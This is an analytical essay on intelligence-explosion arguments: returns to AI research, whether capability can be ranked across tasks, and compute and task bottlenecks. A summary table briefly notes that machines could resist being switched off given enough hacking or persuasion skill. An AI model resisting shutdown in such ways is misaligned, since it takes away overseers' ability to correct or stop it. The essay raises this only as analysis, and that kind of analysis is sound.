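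The estimate assumes that the first systems to match experts cost about as much to run as today's models. They may cost much more, since developers can often improve a model's answers by letting it think for longer. Forethought considers a system that needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI uses all its inference compute for research, leaving none for customers.

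The count of tokens doesn't measure how much the extra workers would achieve. The 17-month example starts from today's doubling time, so it includes no jump in speed when millions of researchers arrive. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 2 million, the equation with $\lambda = 1.40$ gives a speedup of almost 16,000 times. Software quality would first double in about 12 minutes, which is too short a time to finish a serious experiment.

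That absurd result comes from using the equation far outside the data behind it. Economists tested it on inputs that grew by a few per cent a year. It also has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments, and that some discoveries have to come in sequence. Such a limit means that $\lambda$ falls as the workforce grows, which lowers $r$. Eth and Davidson guess that the jump would be much smaller, from a doubling time of six months to one of a month or two.

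Even at today's scale, a $\lambda$ of 1.40 looks too high. It implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, but economists usually expect extra researchers to get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call estimates above 1 unrealistic. They say the data can't separate $\lambda$ from $\beta$ well, and they hope the ratio is more reliable than either number.

Suppose the true $\lambda$ is 1, which is plausible. If the ratio $r$ stays at 1.39, progress takes about 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast. If $\beta$ stays at 1.01 instead, $r$ falls to 0.99 and progress never speeds up, so there is no explosion. We can't tell from the existing data which of these would happen.

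### Who did the research?

Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort, partly because ideas cross between fields. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses "residual connections", an idea that owes much to computer vision work that a count of language papers would miss. Chan and colleagues, who describe Ho and Whitfill's measure as a count of authors, note that a count can also be too broad and include people whose work never helped.

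The error in $r$ depends on how fast the missing effort grew. Suppose software doubled six times while the counted researchers doubled four times, so that $r$ appears to be 1.5. The true value would be 2 if the whole relevant community doubled only three times, and 1 if it doubled six times. Ho and Whitfill think that counting only AI companies is more likely to make the estimate too low than too high, because universities have probably added people and computers more slowly.

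Growing compute, on the other hand, may mean that $r$ would be lower with hardware fixed than the historical figures suggest. Researchers had far more hardware to experiment with each year, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to people may have come from the added hardware. Some new methods also help only at large scale.

The post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* gives figures that show how much this matters. Algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year, while effective research labour grows 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. Staff numbers double each year, but the author uses the lower labour figure because people working in parallel are less productive. If labour caused all of a 3.5-fold improvement, $r$ would be about 2.7. If it caused a quarter, $r$ would be about 0.7. By our calculation, $r$ reaches the threshold of 1 if labour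 caused about three-eighths of the improvement.

Ho and Whitfill's weights put labour just under that line. They give compute a weight of two-thirds, assuming that an input's share of research spending shows how much it contributes. They say their estimates of $r$ should shrink to a third of their size if compute is fixed and only the number of researchers grows. The central values then fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and only the very top of the language-model interval stays above 1. In Chan and colleagues' example, nine doublings would take more than 23 years.

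This is the most damaging test of the restated argument, and it comes from the two researchers whose numbers support the 17-month figure. But the penalty may be too severe. It is based on a fixed amount of experimental compute, although better software can reduce the compute each experiment needs. It also relies on OpenAI's budget for 2024 alone, and spending shares are an indirect measure of what extra researchers would achieve. Epoch AI similarly concluded in earlier work that the record is consistent with a software-driven explosion but is not strong evidence for one, because hardware and software improved together.

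Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments than analyse the old data again. For example, a company could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and count the useful algorithms each group finds. That would measure compute's contribution directly. Testing whether the algorithms still work at the largest scale would cost as much as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it.

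### More researchers or better ones?

The derivation relied on $E = kA$, which holds exactly only if $A$ measures the efficiency of *running* a model. If each copy needs half as much compute, the same hardware runs twice as many copies. But the estimates for language models and computer vision measure the efficiency of *training*, and those for reinforcement learning measure how little practice a system needs. Nobody knows whether the returns are the same for efficiency in running models. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though some of that comes from cheaper hardware. If software explains most of the fall, the relevant $r$ could be higher than the estimates.

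More efficient training mainly gives a company a better model for the same money. To fit this into the equation, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. The actual rise could easily be larger. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, a more capable model adds more to research than they assume, and the true $r$ is higher.

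It could also be too high. Ho and Whitfill point out that progress has plausibly been much slower if we measure it by intelligence instead of compute saved, which would lower $r$. They also doubt that a model of a growing number of AIs captures what people mean by an intelligence explosion, since infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably change very little. To settle which correction is larger, we would need to know how many ordinary researchers a model twice as intelligent is worth, and intelligence still has no agreed scale.

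## Whether intelligence can be ranked across tasks, and whether the argument needs it

The growth models need a measure of how much better one machine is than another, but which machine is better can depend on the task. The argument may not need a single scale of intelligence, though, because the self-improvement loop depends on skill at AI research.

### Outright ranking

We can rank agents on each task by how well they do it. One agent outranks another *outright* if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. If neither agent outranks the other outright, their overall order depends on how much weight we give each task. The scores in this table are invented.

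| Agent | Writing research code | Finding security holes | Persuading people | Repairing machines | Average, equal weights | Average, AI company's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 30 | 20 | 55 | 74 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 57.5 | 51 |

The AI company gives research code 50 per cent of the weight, security holes 30 per cent and the other two tasks 10 per cent each. This puts A first, whereas equal weights would put it last. Both weightings are reasonable, since the first suits a company that wants an artificial researcher and the second suits someone who wants an all-round assistant. B never falls behind C, whatever the weights, because B does at least as well as C on every task.

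The ranking under equal weights depends on how we list the tasks, so equal weights are not neutral. If we split "writing research code" into three tasks and each agent's score is the same on all three, A comes first with 67, ahead of B with 63 and C with 55.

The more tasks there are, the less often one agent is better than another at all of them, which is what ranking them outright requires. If being better at one task had no connection with being better at another, then with four tasks, one agent would beat the other on every task in only one pair out of eight. With twelve tasks, it would be one pair in 2,048. So the number of machines we can rank outright depends on how strongly their abilities are correlated.

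### Weighting tasks by simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose weights for every task that a computer could describe. They picture an agent in an "environment" that sends it observations and rewards, with a total reward of at most 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program gets 1/128 the weight of one with a 3-bit program. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor. An intelligent agent prefers the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen, so they want agents with this habit to score higher on average.

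The measure gives sensible results in some cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was superb at chess but useless at nearly everything else. It ranks below a crude program that remembers which actions have brought rewards, because that program can learn a little in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in, ranks highest, but no real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. They suggest that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, so their measure doesn't yet help anyone decide whether a machine is smarter than us.

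Others object to giving simpler environments more weight. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments take more than 100 bits of code to specify, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that take 100 bits or fewer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

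The ranking also depends on the programming language, because the length of a program does. Suppose that a maze takes 3 bits to describe and a card game takes 10. Agent X scores 0.2 in the maze and 1 at cards, while agent Y scores 0.3 in the maze and 0 at cards. Y ranks higher, by 0.038 to 0.026. In a language with a short built-in command for the card game, the two lengths might be swapped, and X would then rank higher, by 0.125 to 0.0003.

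Legg and Hutter admit that the order can change in this way, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the language is simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that with an awkward enough choice of language, AIXI scores close to the minimum and any computable strategy can score close to the maximum.

Even with a natural language, the weights cover all possible worlds, not just ours. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start out knowing nothing about Earth. To judge what a machine could do to us, we need weights based on the tasks that matter in our world.

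### What no free lunch proves

Another option is to give every possible problem the same weight, but then no learner has more general ability than any other. Suppose a learner has seen some examples labelled "yes" or "no" and has to label a new one. Of all the possible labellings that fit the examples already seen, half label the new one "yes" and half label it "no", so any method of guessing is right half the time on average. David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996, one of several results known as *no-free-lunch theorems*.

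Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that these theorems don't show that every problem needs its own specialised learner, as people sometimes claim, because nearly all of the equally weighted problems are pure noise. Data with a pattern can be compressed, since a short program can reproduce it. Real data sets can be compressed a great deal, but fewer than one random string in a billion billion billion can be shortened by 100 bits.

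Goldblum and colleagues also found that different kinds of real data have patterns in common. They rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks as pictures and gave them to neural networks designed for images. The networks learned to make useful predictions, although the data had no visual structure. GPT-3, an early language model, favoured simple number sequences over complex ones, and so did untrained language models. A learner with a general preference for simple patterns can therefore do well at many real tasks.

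The theorems do show that no learner is best at every *conceivable* task. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player gets ten dollars for each "yes" until the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A player clever enough to learn the pattern dies, while one who never noticed it may survive. Good's machine can therefore exist only if the list of intellectual activities leaves out games like this one. This restriction is mild and gives no reason to think such a machine is impossible in a world as structured as ours.

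### Davis and Bensinger

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised the ranking problem in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He said that Bostrom treats intelligence as "a potentially infinite quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value", and that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power. Elephants have bigger brains than mice but are not superintelligent compared with them. We also don't know enough about what makes Einstein cleverer than the village idiot to say how hard it would be to surpass Einstein.

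Rob Bensinger replied in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom doesn't rely on a single number. Bostrom calls it a simplification, offers his equations only as illustrations, and says that a profile of many abilities could replace it. Bostrom also says that learning an AI had an IQ of 6,455 would give us no idea what it could do, because it might just have a set of tricks for solving IQ tests.

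Bensinger is right about what Bostrom wrote, but his reply leaves Bostrom with more to prove. A machine that raises its intelligence gets better at everything if intelligence is one number, but if intelligence is a set of separate abilities, the machine might repeatedly improve at programming while its other abilities lag far behind. Bensinger lists this as one of five questions the argument has to answer, and he doesn't claim to have settled it.

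He does defend the use of vague quantities. He imagines a Sumerian merchant who predicts, soon after the invention of writing, that it will make "society's knowledge level" grow faster and faster. Nobody could have measured that level, but the merchant would have understood the future better than people who expected nothing to change. A vague quantity can support a vague prediction like this one, but not a date for superintelligence or a claim that machines will become a thousand times more intelligent.

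Bensinger's best answer to the elephant is speed. Like Yudkowsky, he imagines minds that think a million times faster than ours. Davis objects that running faster only saves time, but saving time is enough to rank one mind above another outright. A faster copy of a mind can do everything the original can, and it does better whenever there is a deadline. So if people built a machine that matched a human expert at every task, they could make it outrank the expert by running it faster. This ranking doesn't require a scale of intelligence. The advantage would be smaller on tasks that also involve waiting for equipment or experiments.

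### How the capabilities index works

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score based on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that the paper behind the index put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale.

This kind of fit usually relies on a curve of the form

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

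where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an $a$ of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 27 per cent, one at 140 should score 50 per cent and one at 150 should score 73 per cent. A computer adjusts all the capabilities and difficulties together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link their tests.

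In this formula, the model with the higher $C$ has the higher expected score on *every* benchmark. Anyone who relies on such an index therefore assumes that a single ranking holds across all benchmarks and treats each exception as noise. Whether that is a good approximation depends on how strongly the models' abilities correlate.

### Do AI abilities rise together?

AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Zhu took scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and found 96 entries (each one model at one setting) with results on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations. In a version with three factors, the first accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks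 share.

Other studies have found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, reports that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the total variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the equivalent figure at 90 per cent, though for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

A correlation of 0.79 still leaves many pairs of models without an outright ranking. If scores follow a bell curve and every two tasks have this correlation, then by our calculation one model beats the other on all twelve tasks in about 42 per cent of pairs, compared with one in 2,048 if the tasks were uncorrelated. The remaining pairs, which are the majority, can't be ranked until someone chooses how much weight to give each task. Models released in the same month are probably harder to rank than a random pair, because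 tasks are correlated partly because newer models are better at most things. Release date accounts for about half the variation in Zhu's main factor.

The number of separate abilities that an analysis finds depends partly on its statistical method. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an analysis of 29 models that found three abilities, namely comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Zhu cites another analysis that found eight abilities among 60 models. Zhu also ran a more practical test, hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For benchmarks that imitate paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The advantage of three factors disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods, though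 those methods were less accurate overall.

Some evidence also suggests that a general score would miss certain abilities. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on six kinds of creative task and found a common factor behind the scores. The factor remained almost as strong after adjusting for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on a test of writing short programs barely correlated (0.04) with scores on a test of difficult general knowledge, though the sample was small.

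These studies compare models with other models, so they don't show how each ability compares with ours. Suppose programming and household repair skills were perfectly correlated across models. The best model could still be better than any person at programming and worse than a child at repairs. Cunningham and colleagues report this kind of unevenness within AI research. Recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but usually fail at complex debugging.

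The correlations may also arise because AI companies want to sell general-purpose models, so they give each new one more computing power and train it for many kinds of work at once. That alone would make its abilities rise together. In an intelligence explosion, this cause would be weaker if automated researchers worked mainly on making better automated researchers, and skill at research might then improve faster than other abilities.

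### Ranking tasks by human time

METR ranks tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them, and ranks models by their time horizon, the estimated length of task that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A horizon is easier to interpret than an index score because it is given in a familiar unit, human working time.

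The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines. That assumption is often wrong for individual tasks. For example, multiplying two long numbers takes a person several minutes and a computer almost no time. So the horizon is an average over the tasks METR chose, which are mostly software tasks, and a model with a five-hour horizon won't succeed on half its attempts at every kind of five-hour job.

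Which of two models ranks higher can also depend on the success rate required. Suppose model X completes half of ten-hour tasks and 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, while model Y completes half of six-hour tasks and 80 per cent of two-hour tasks. X has the longer horizon at 50 per cent, but Y does at 80 per cent. Someone who can check the work and try again might prefer X, and someone who can't might prefer Y.

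*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above about 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, so the true figure could be 17 hours or 170. So for the strongest models, the time horizon gives neither a reliable ranking nor a reliable growth rate.

### From village idiot to Einstein

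On Bostrom's scale, the village idiot is much closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence, so a machine that took decades to match the village idiot might pass Einstein soon afterwards. We can check how quickly machines cross the human range only on particular tasks, and the time varies enormously from task to task.

| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, all programs | Ordinary amateur, 1967 | World champion, 1997 | 30 years |
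| ARC-AGI-3 games, all leading models | Below 1 per cent, March 2026 | Fewer moves than the median person on most levels, September 2026 | 6 months |
| Go, one program's training | Random moves | Better than the best people | 3 days |

Chess fits Bostrom's picture badly. Programs took thirty years to get from amateur to champion, so people had plenty of warning. The human range of Elo ratings is also wider than the gap between the best people and the best programs. An ordinary club player is rated perhaps 1,500, the best people are a little above 2,800, and the best programs are around 3,600, although programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

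The other two rows are closer to what Bostrom had in mind, but neither is a clean test. The ARC-AGI-3 result shows models overtaking the median person, not the most skilled. The Go program, AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days, but researchers had already spent decades working out how to build such a program. Go therefore took days or decades, depending on whether we time one system's training or the whole field's progress.

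So there is no general rule that machines cross the human range quickly. A quick crossing would matter most in AI research, where a machine that went from mediocre to brilliant within months could speed up the development of its successors. We can't infer from chess or other games whether this will happen. Bensinger argues that if random genetic variation can produce an Einstein in one generation, deliberate engineering should be able to do much more. This is a fair reason to think that Einstein is not near the limit, but we can't use it to estimate how long the engineering would take.

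### Replacing intelligence with research skill

When Chalmers applies the argument to particular abilities, he needs only what he calls a *self-amplifying* capacity, an ability that helps whoever has it create systems with more of the same ability. In his example, if people can create systems that program better than they do, and those systems can create still better ones, then programming ability will explode. Any other ability that rises along with programming will explode too.

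That last step depends on how much the other ability improves when programming ability does. If programming ability improves by 10 per cent per generation, it rises about a hundredfold in 49 generations. An ability that improves by half a per cent for each one per cent gain in programming rises about tenfold in that time, and one that has no connection with programming doesn't rise at all.

Thorstad accepts that it may be possible to restate the argument without relying on general intelligence. His objection that intelligence and design ability can vary independently counts against anyone who expects a machine to be good at AI research just because it scores well on general tests, but not against someone who starts with a machine that has already shown it can do AI research. However, if the two vary as independently as Thorstad says, machines that are brilliant at AI research might be ordinary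 at everything else.

AI research takes several skills, including having ideas, writing code, finding bugs and choosing experiments. The ranking problem therefore returns on a smaller scale, but here we can solve it by weighting each skill by how much it speeds up the next improvement. To rank two automated researchers, we could give them the same computers for a month and compare how much computing power their new methods save. The weights would change as the machines improved. Once code takes almost no time or effort to produce, writing it faster adds little, and a machine that chooses better experiments moves up the ranking.

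The strength of the loop also doesn't depend on the units in which we measure capability. Suppose that when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, capability rises by 2 per cent, and that each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.3 per cent to research effort. The 1 per cent gain in efficiency then adds 0.6 per cent to research effort. If we measure capability by the square of the same number, the first figure becomes 4 per cent and the second 0.15 per cent, but the gain in research effort is still 0.6 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the choice of scale cancels out in this way. Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration therefore doesn't depend on having a single agreed scale of intelligence.

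### Narrow and broad capabilities

The scale cancels because capability is only a step between one improvement in algorithms and the next. Effects on the rest of the world don't have this advantage. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide AI capabilities into two kinds. *Narrow* capabilities, $C_1$, help to improve algorithms. *Broad* capabilities, $C_2$, are the ones that raise economic output. Better algorithms ($A$) improve both kinds, but only the narrow ones feed back into research. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms is

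$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} > 1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity. The first term is the effect of existing algorithms on the speed of further improvement, and the second is the effect through narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities don't appear anywhere, so a company's algorithms could improve faster and faster while its models got hardly any better at teaching, nursing or running a business.

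Broad capabilities accelerate only if enough of the gain carries over to them. Their growth rate is the growth rate of $A$ multiplied by $\varepsilon_{C_2,A}$, the percentage by which they improve when algorithms get 1 per cent better. Cunningham and colleagues add a term to the condition for any change in this carry-over as algorithms improve:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} + \frac{d \log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d \log A} > 1$$

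Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2. By the time algorithms are ten times as efficient, their growth rate has risen by a factor of $10^{0.2}$, or about 58 per cent. If the last term is zero, the growth rate of broad capabilities rises by the same amount. If it is −0.3, the carry-over has halved, so broad capabilities are growing about 21 per cent more slowly than at the start. In that case, improvement would be accelerating inside the company while progress outside it slowed down.

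Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is the more likely of the two in the near term. Computers are already better than people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and AI systems can often check their own answers in mathematics, games and software. Messier work may need data that nobody has collected. They imagine AI solving old mathematical puzzles and finding new materials through computational chemistry, while progress is slow in fields where results are harder to check.

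There is some evidence that gains would carry over. When Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the ECI, they estimate that the last term is close to zero, because ECI scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But the ECI consists of benchmarks, which are mostly tasks that are easy to mark, so it is poor evidence about abilities that nobody knows how to test. The scores also come from years when developers were training their models for many kinds of work at once.

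A narrow explosion could also become broad. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system pursuing better benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would help with the messy tasks that had been holding back the broad capabilities. Whether the explosion became broad would then depend on what the machine researchers happened to discover.

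### What survives without a single scale

Some of the argument's conclusions need no overall ranking of minds, and others have no clear meaning without one.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI research keeps speeding up by itself | Skill at AI research that grows fast enough to outpace the difficulty of new ideas |
| Machines outrank people outright | Gains that carry over to every task people do, or separate training for each |
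| Machines become a thousand times more intelligent than us | An agreed measure of intelligence |
| Machines can resist being switched off | Enough of the particular skills this takes, such as hacking or persuasion |

The ranking problem has little effect on the growth models, because they are about the claim in the first row. It weakens the thousandfold claim most. Thorstad asks anyone who makes such a claim to say what kind of intelligence has grown so much, and why more of it should bring the power to design better machines or to overpower people. They can answer by naming the tasks, but then the answer is about those tasks, and "a thousand times more intelligent" adds nothing to it.

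## Whether compute, unautomated tasks or time would slow the loop

Besides skill, automated researchers would need computers for experiments and training, people to do the tasks they can't do, and time for each new model to finish training. A shortage of any of these might stop AI research from speeding up at all, or might only limit how fast it gets.

### Experimental compute

The effect of a shortage of experiments depends on how well research labour can substitute for experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using estimates of staff numbers, wages, computing power and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

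Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{c}$$

Here $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage and $c$ is the price of a unit of compute. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is above 1 if compute and staff are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements. Its estimated value is 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per researcher. On that estimate, a shortage of experiments would not prevent an explosion, which would again depend on whether $r$ is above 1.

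Their second version of the calculation gives the opposite answer. A trial on a tiny model may not show whether an idea works in a huge one, so useful experiments may have to grow along with the best models. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment a tenth the size of that run costs five times as much as before. Whitfill and Wu found that such near-frontier experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if they couldn't replace experiments with researchers. This version's estimate of $\sigma$ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

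When $\sigma$ is below 1, fixed experimental compute caps research effort. An explosion would then require new ideas to become so much *easier* to find as algorithms improve that even a fixed human staff could set one off. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

Neither version is reliable. If the first were right, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely. The second depends on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in the same year.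 An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The disagreement depends on how small an informative experiment can be. If researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from runs a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same computers. Compute would still limit the number of experiments if that advantage stayed fixed. But if automated researchers kept getting better at predicting from small runs, the number of useful experiments they could run on the same computers would keep growing.

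A ceiling can also be high enough that research speeds up a great deal before reaching it. Suppose compute has two-thirds of the weight in research, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, and research labour becomes unlimited. By our calculation, research effort can then rise to at most 1.5 times its starting level if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but to about 38 times if $\sigma$ is 0.9. We therefore need to know how strongly labour and compute complement each other, not only that they do.

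*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a forum post, imagines a company with as much compute as a present-day AI company, but far fewer researchers and much less time. The post argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with vastly more and faster researchers to make much more. That doesn't follow if labour and compute are complements. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and the same weights as before, cutting the staff to a tenth reduces research effort to a quarter, while a tenfold increase in staff raises it by only 43 per cent. Present-day companies may have roughly the right number of researchers for their computers, in which case losing most of them would slow progress far more than adding many would speed it up.

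### Gains that need bigger training runs

Some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a run of $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations but makes a run of $10^{25}$ operations a thousand times as efficient. If the gain grows smoothly between those points, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. A company that adopted this method and then increased its training compute 4.5-fold a year, roughly the trend since 2010, would appear to improve its algorithms by 50 per cent a year even if it had no new ideas.

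Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the historical record looks like this. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed important innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other published work that the remaining innovations added less than another tenfold. Together that is less than a hundredfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

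They then compared old and new methods in training runs of different sizes and found that much of the missing gain comes from methods that help more as compute increases. One is the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Another is a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

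This matters for a software-driven explosion because the growth models estimate $r$ from years in which compute was growing quickly. If the hardware stops growing, gains that depended on larger training runs stop too. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. Economists usually assume that capability $C$ is algorithmic efficiency $A$ multiplied by training compute $T$. Suppose instead that

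$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Better algorithms now help only until $A$ reaches $T$. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Algorithms, $A$ | Usual model, $T = 10$ | Extreme case, $T = 10$ | Extreme case, $T = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 20 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 400 |

If $T$ is fixed at 10, capability cannot exceed $T^2$, or 100, however good the algorithms are. A million brilliant researchers could raise $A$ from 10 to 100, but capability would not rise until somebody built a larger computer.

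Cunningham and colleagues also give the reply that researchers may have discovered methods that suit large runs because companies were planning large runs. If compute had been fixed, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that make better use of the computers they had, and automated researchers with fixed compute might do the same. Economists call this *directed technical change*.

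The reply is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. University researchers have always worked with small computers, so they already had a reason to improve small training runs, yet the gains at small scale were under a hundredfold in eleven years. Today's largest training runs are already enormous, which is a better reason to doubt the extreme case. If someone discovered a design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, companies might get most of the benefit on the hardware they already have. But automated researchers would need to find one such design after another to keep the loop going.

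### Tasks that machines can't do

Most estimates of $r$ describe what happens once AI does all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether progress could take off earlier, while people still do some of the research and the numbers of people and chips stay fixed.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute, so doing the same task better counts as a gain in efficiency. He assumes that research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, and that the company assigns people and computers to tasks optimally.

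The table shows total research output under his formula, as a multiple of what the human staff would achieve alone. AI labour is the amount of work the AI systems can supply compared with that staff.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the staff | AI labour 1,000 times the staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | 134,000 |

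When AI can do only half the tasks in a research department, even unlimited AI labour raises output less than sixfold, because people have to do the rest. This is the problem of weak links again. But when AI labour is equivalent to only ten times the human staff, raising the share of tasks it can do from 90 to 99 per cent adds no output, because the same computers have to cover more tasks. Output becomes very large only if AI becomes both more capable and more efficient.

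An explosion therefore requires two returns to be above 1. The *efficiency return* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is the $r$ of the growth models, except that it measures how efficiently models run, not how efficiently they are trained. The *capability return* is the number of times the ceiling in the right-hand column doubles for the same doubling of effort. If either return stays below 1, progress eventually slows down, however high the other is.

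Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year and staff numbers about 2.4-fold, which puts the return just above 1.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to more compute. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. These inputs are uncertain, so he also draws 200,000 random combinations of them.

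| Return | Main estimate | 95% interval | Draws in which it is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

The 49 per cent is the share of input combinations that met both conditions in Tadepalli's model. He chose the range of each input to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give a different percentage. He says the figure is not the probability of an explosion.

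He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it gave the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws. Efficiency progress is also what researchers most need to measure, because none of the draws in the slowest fifth for it produces an intelligence explosion, compared with 85 per cent in the fastest fifth.

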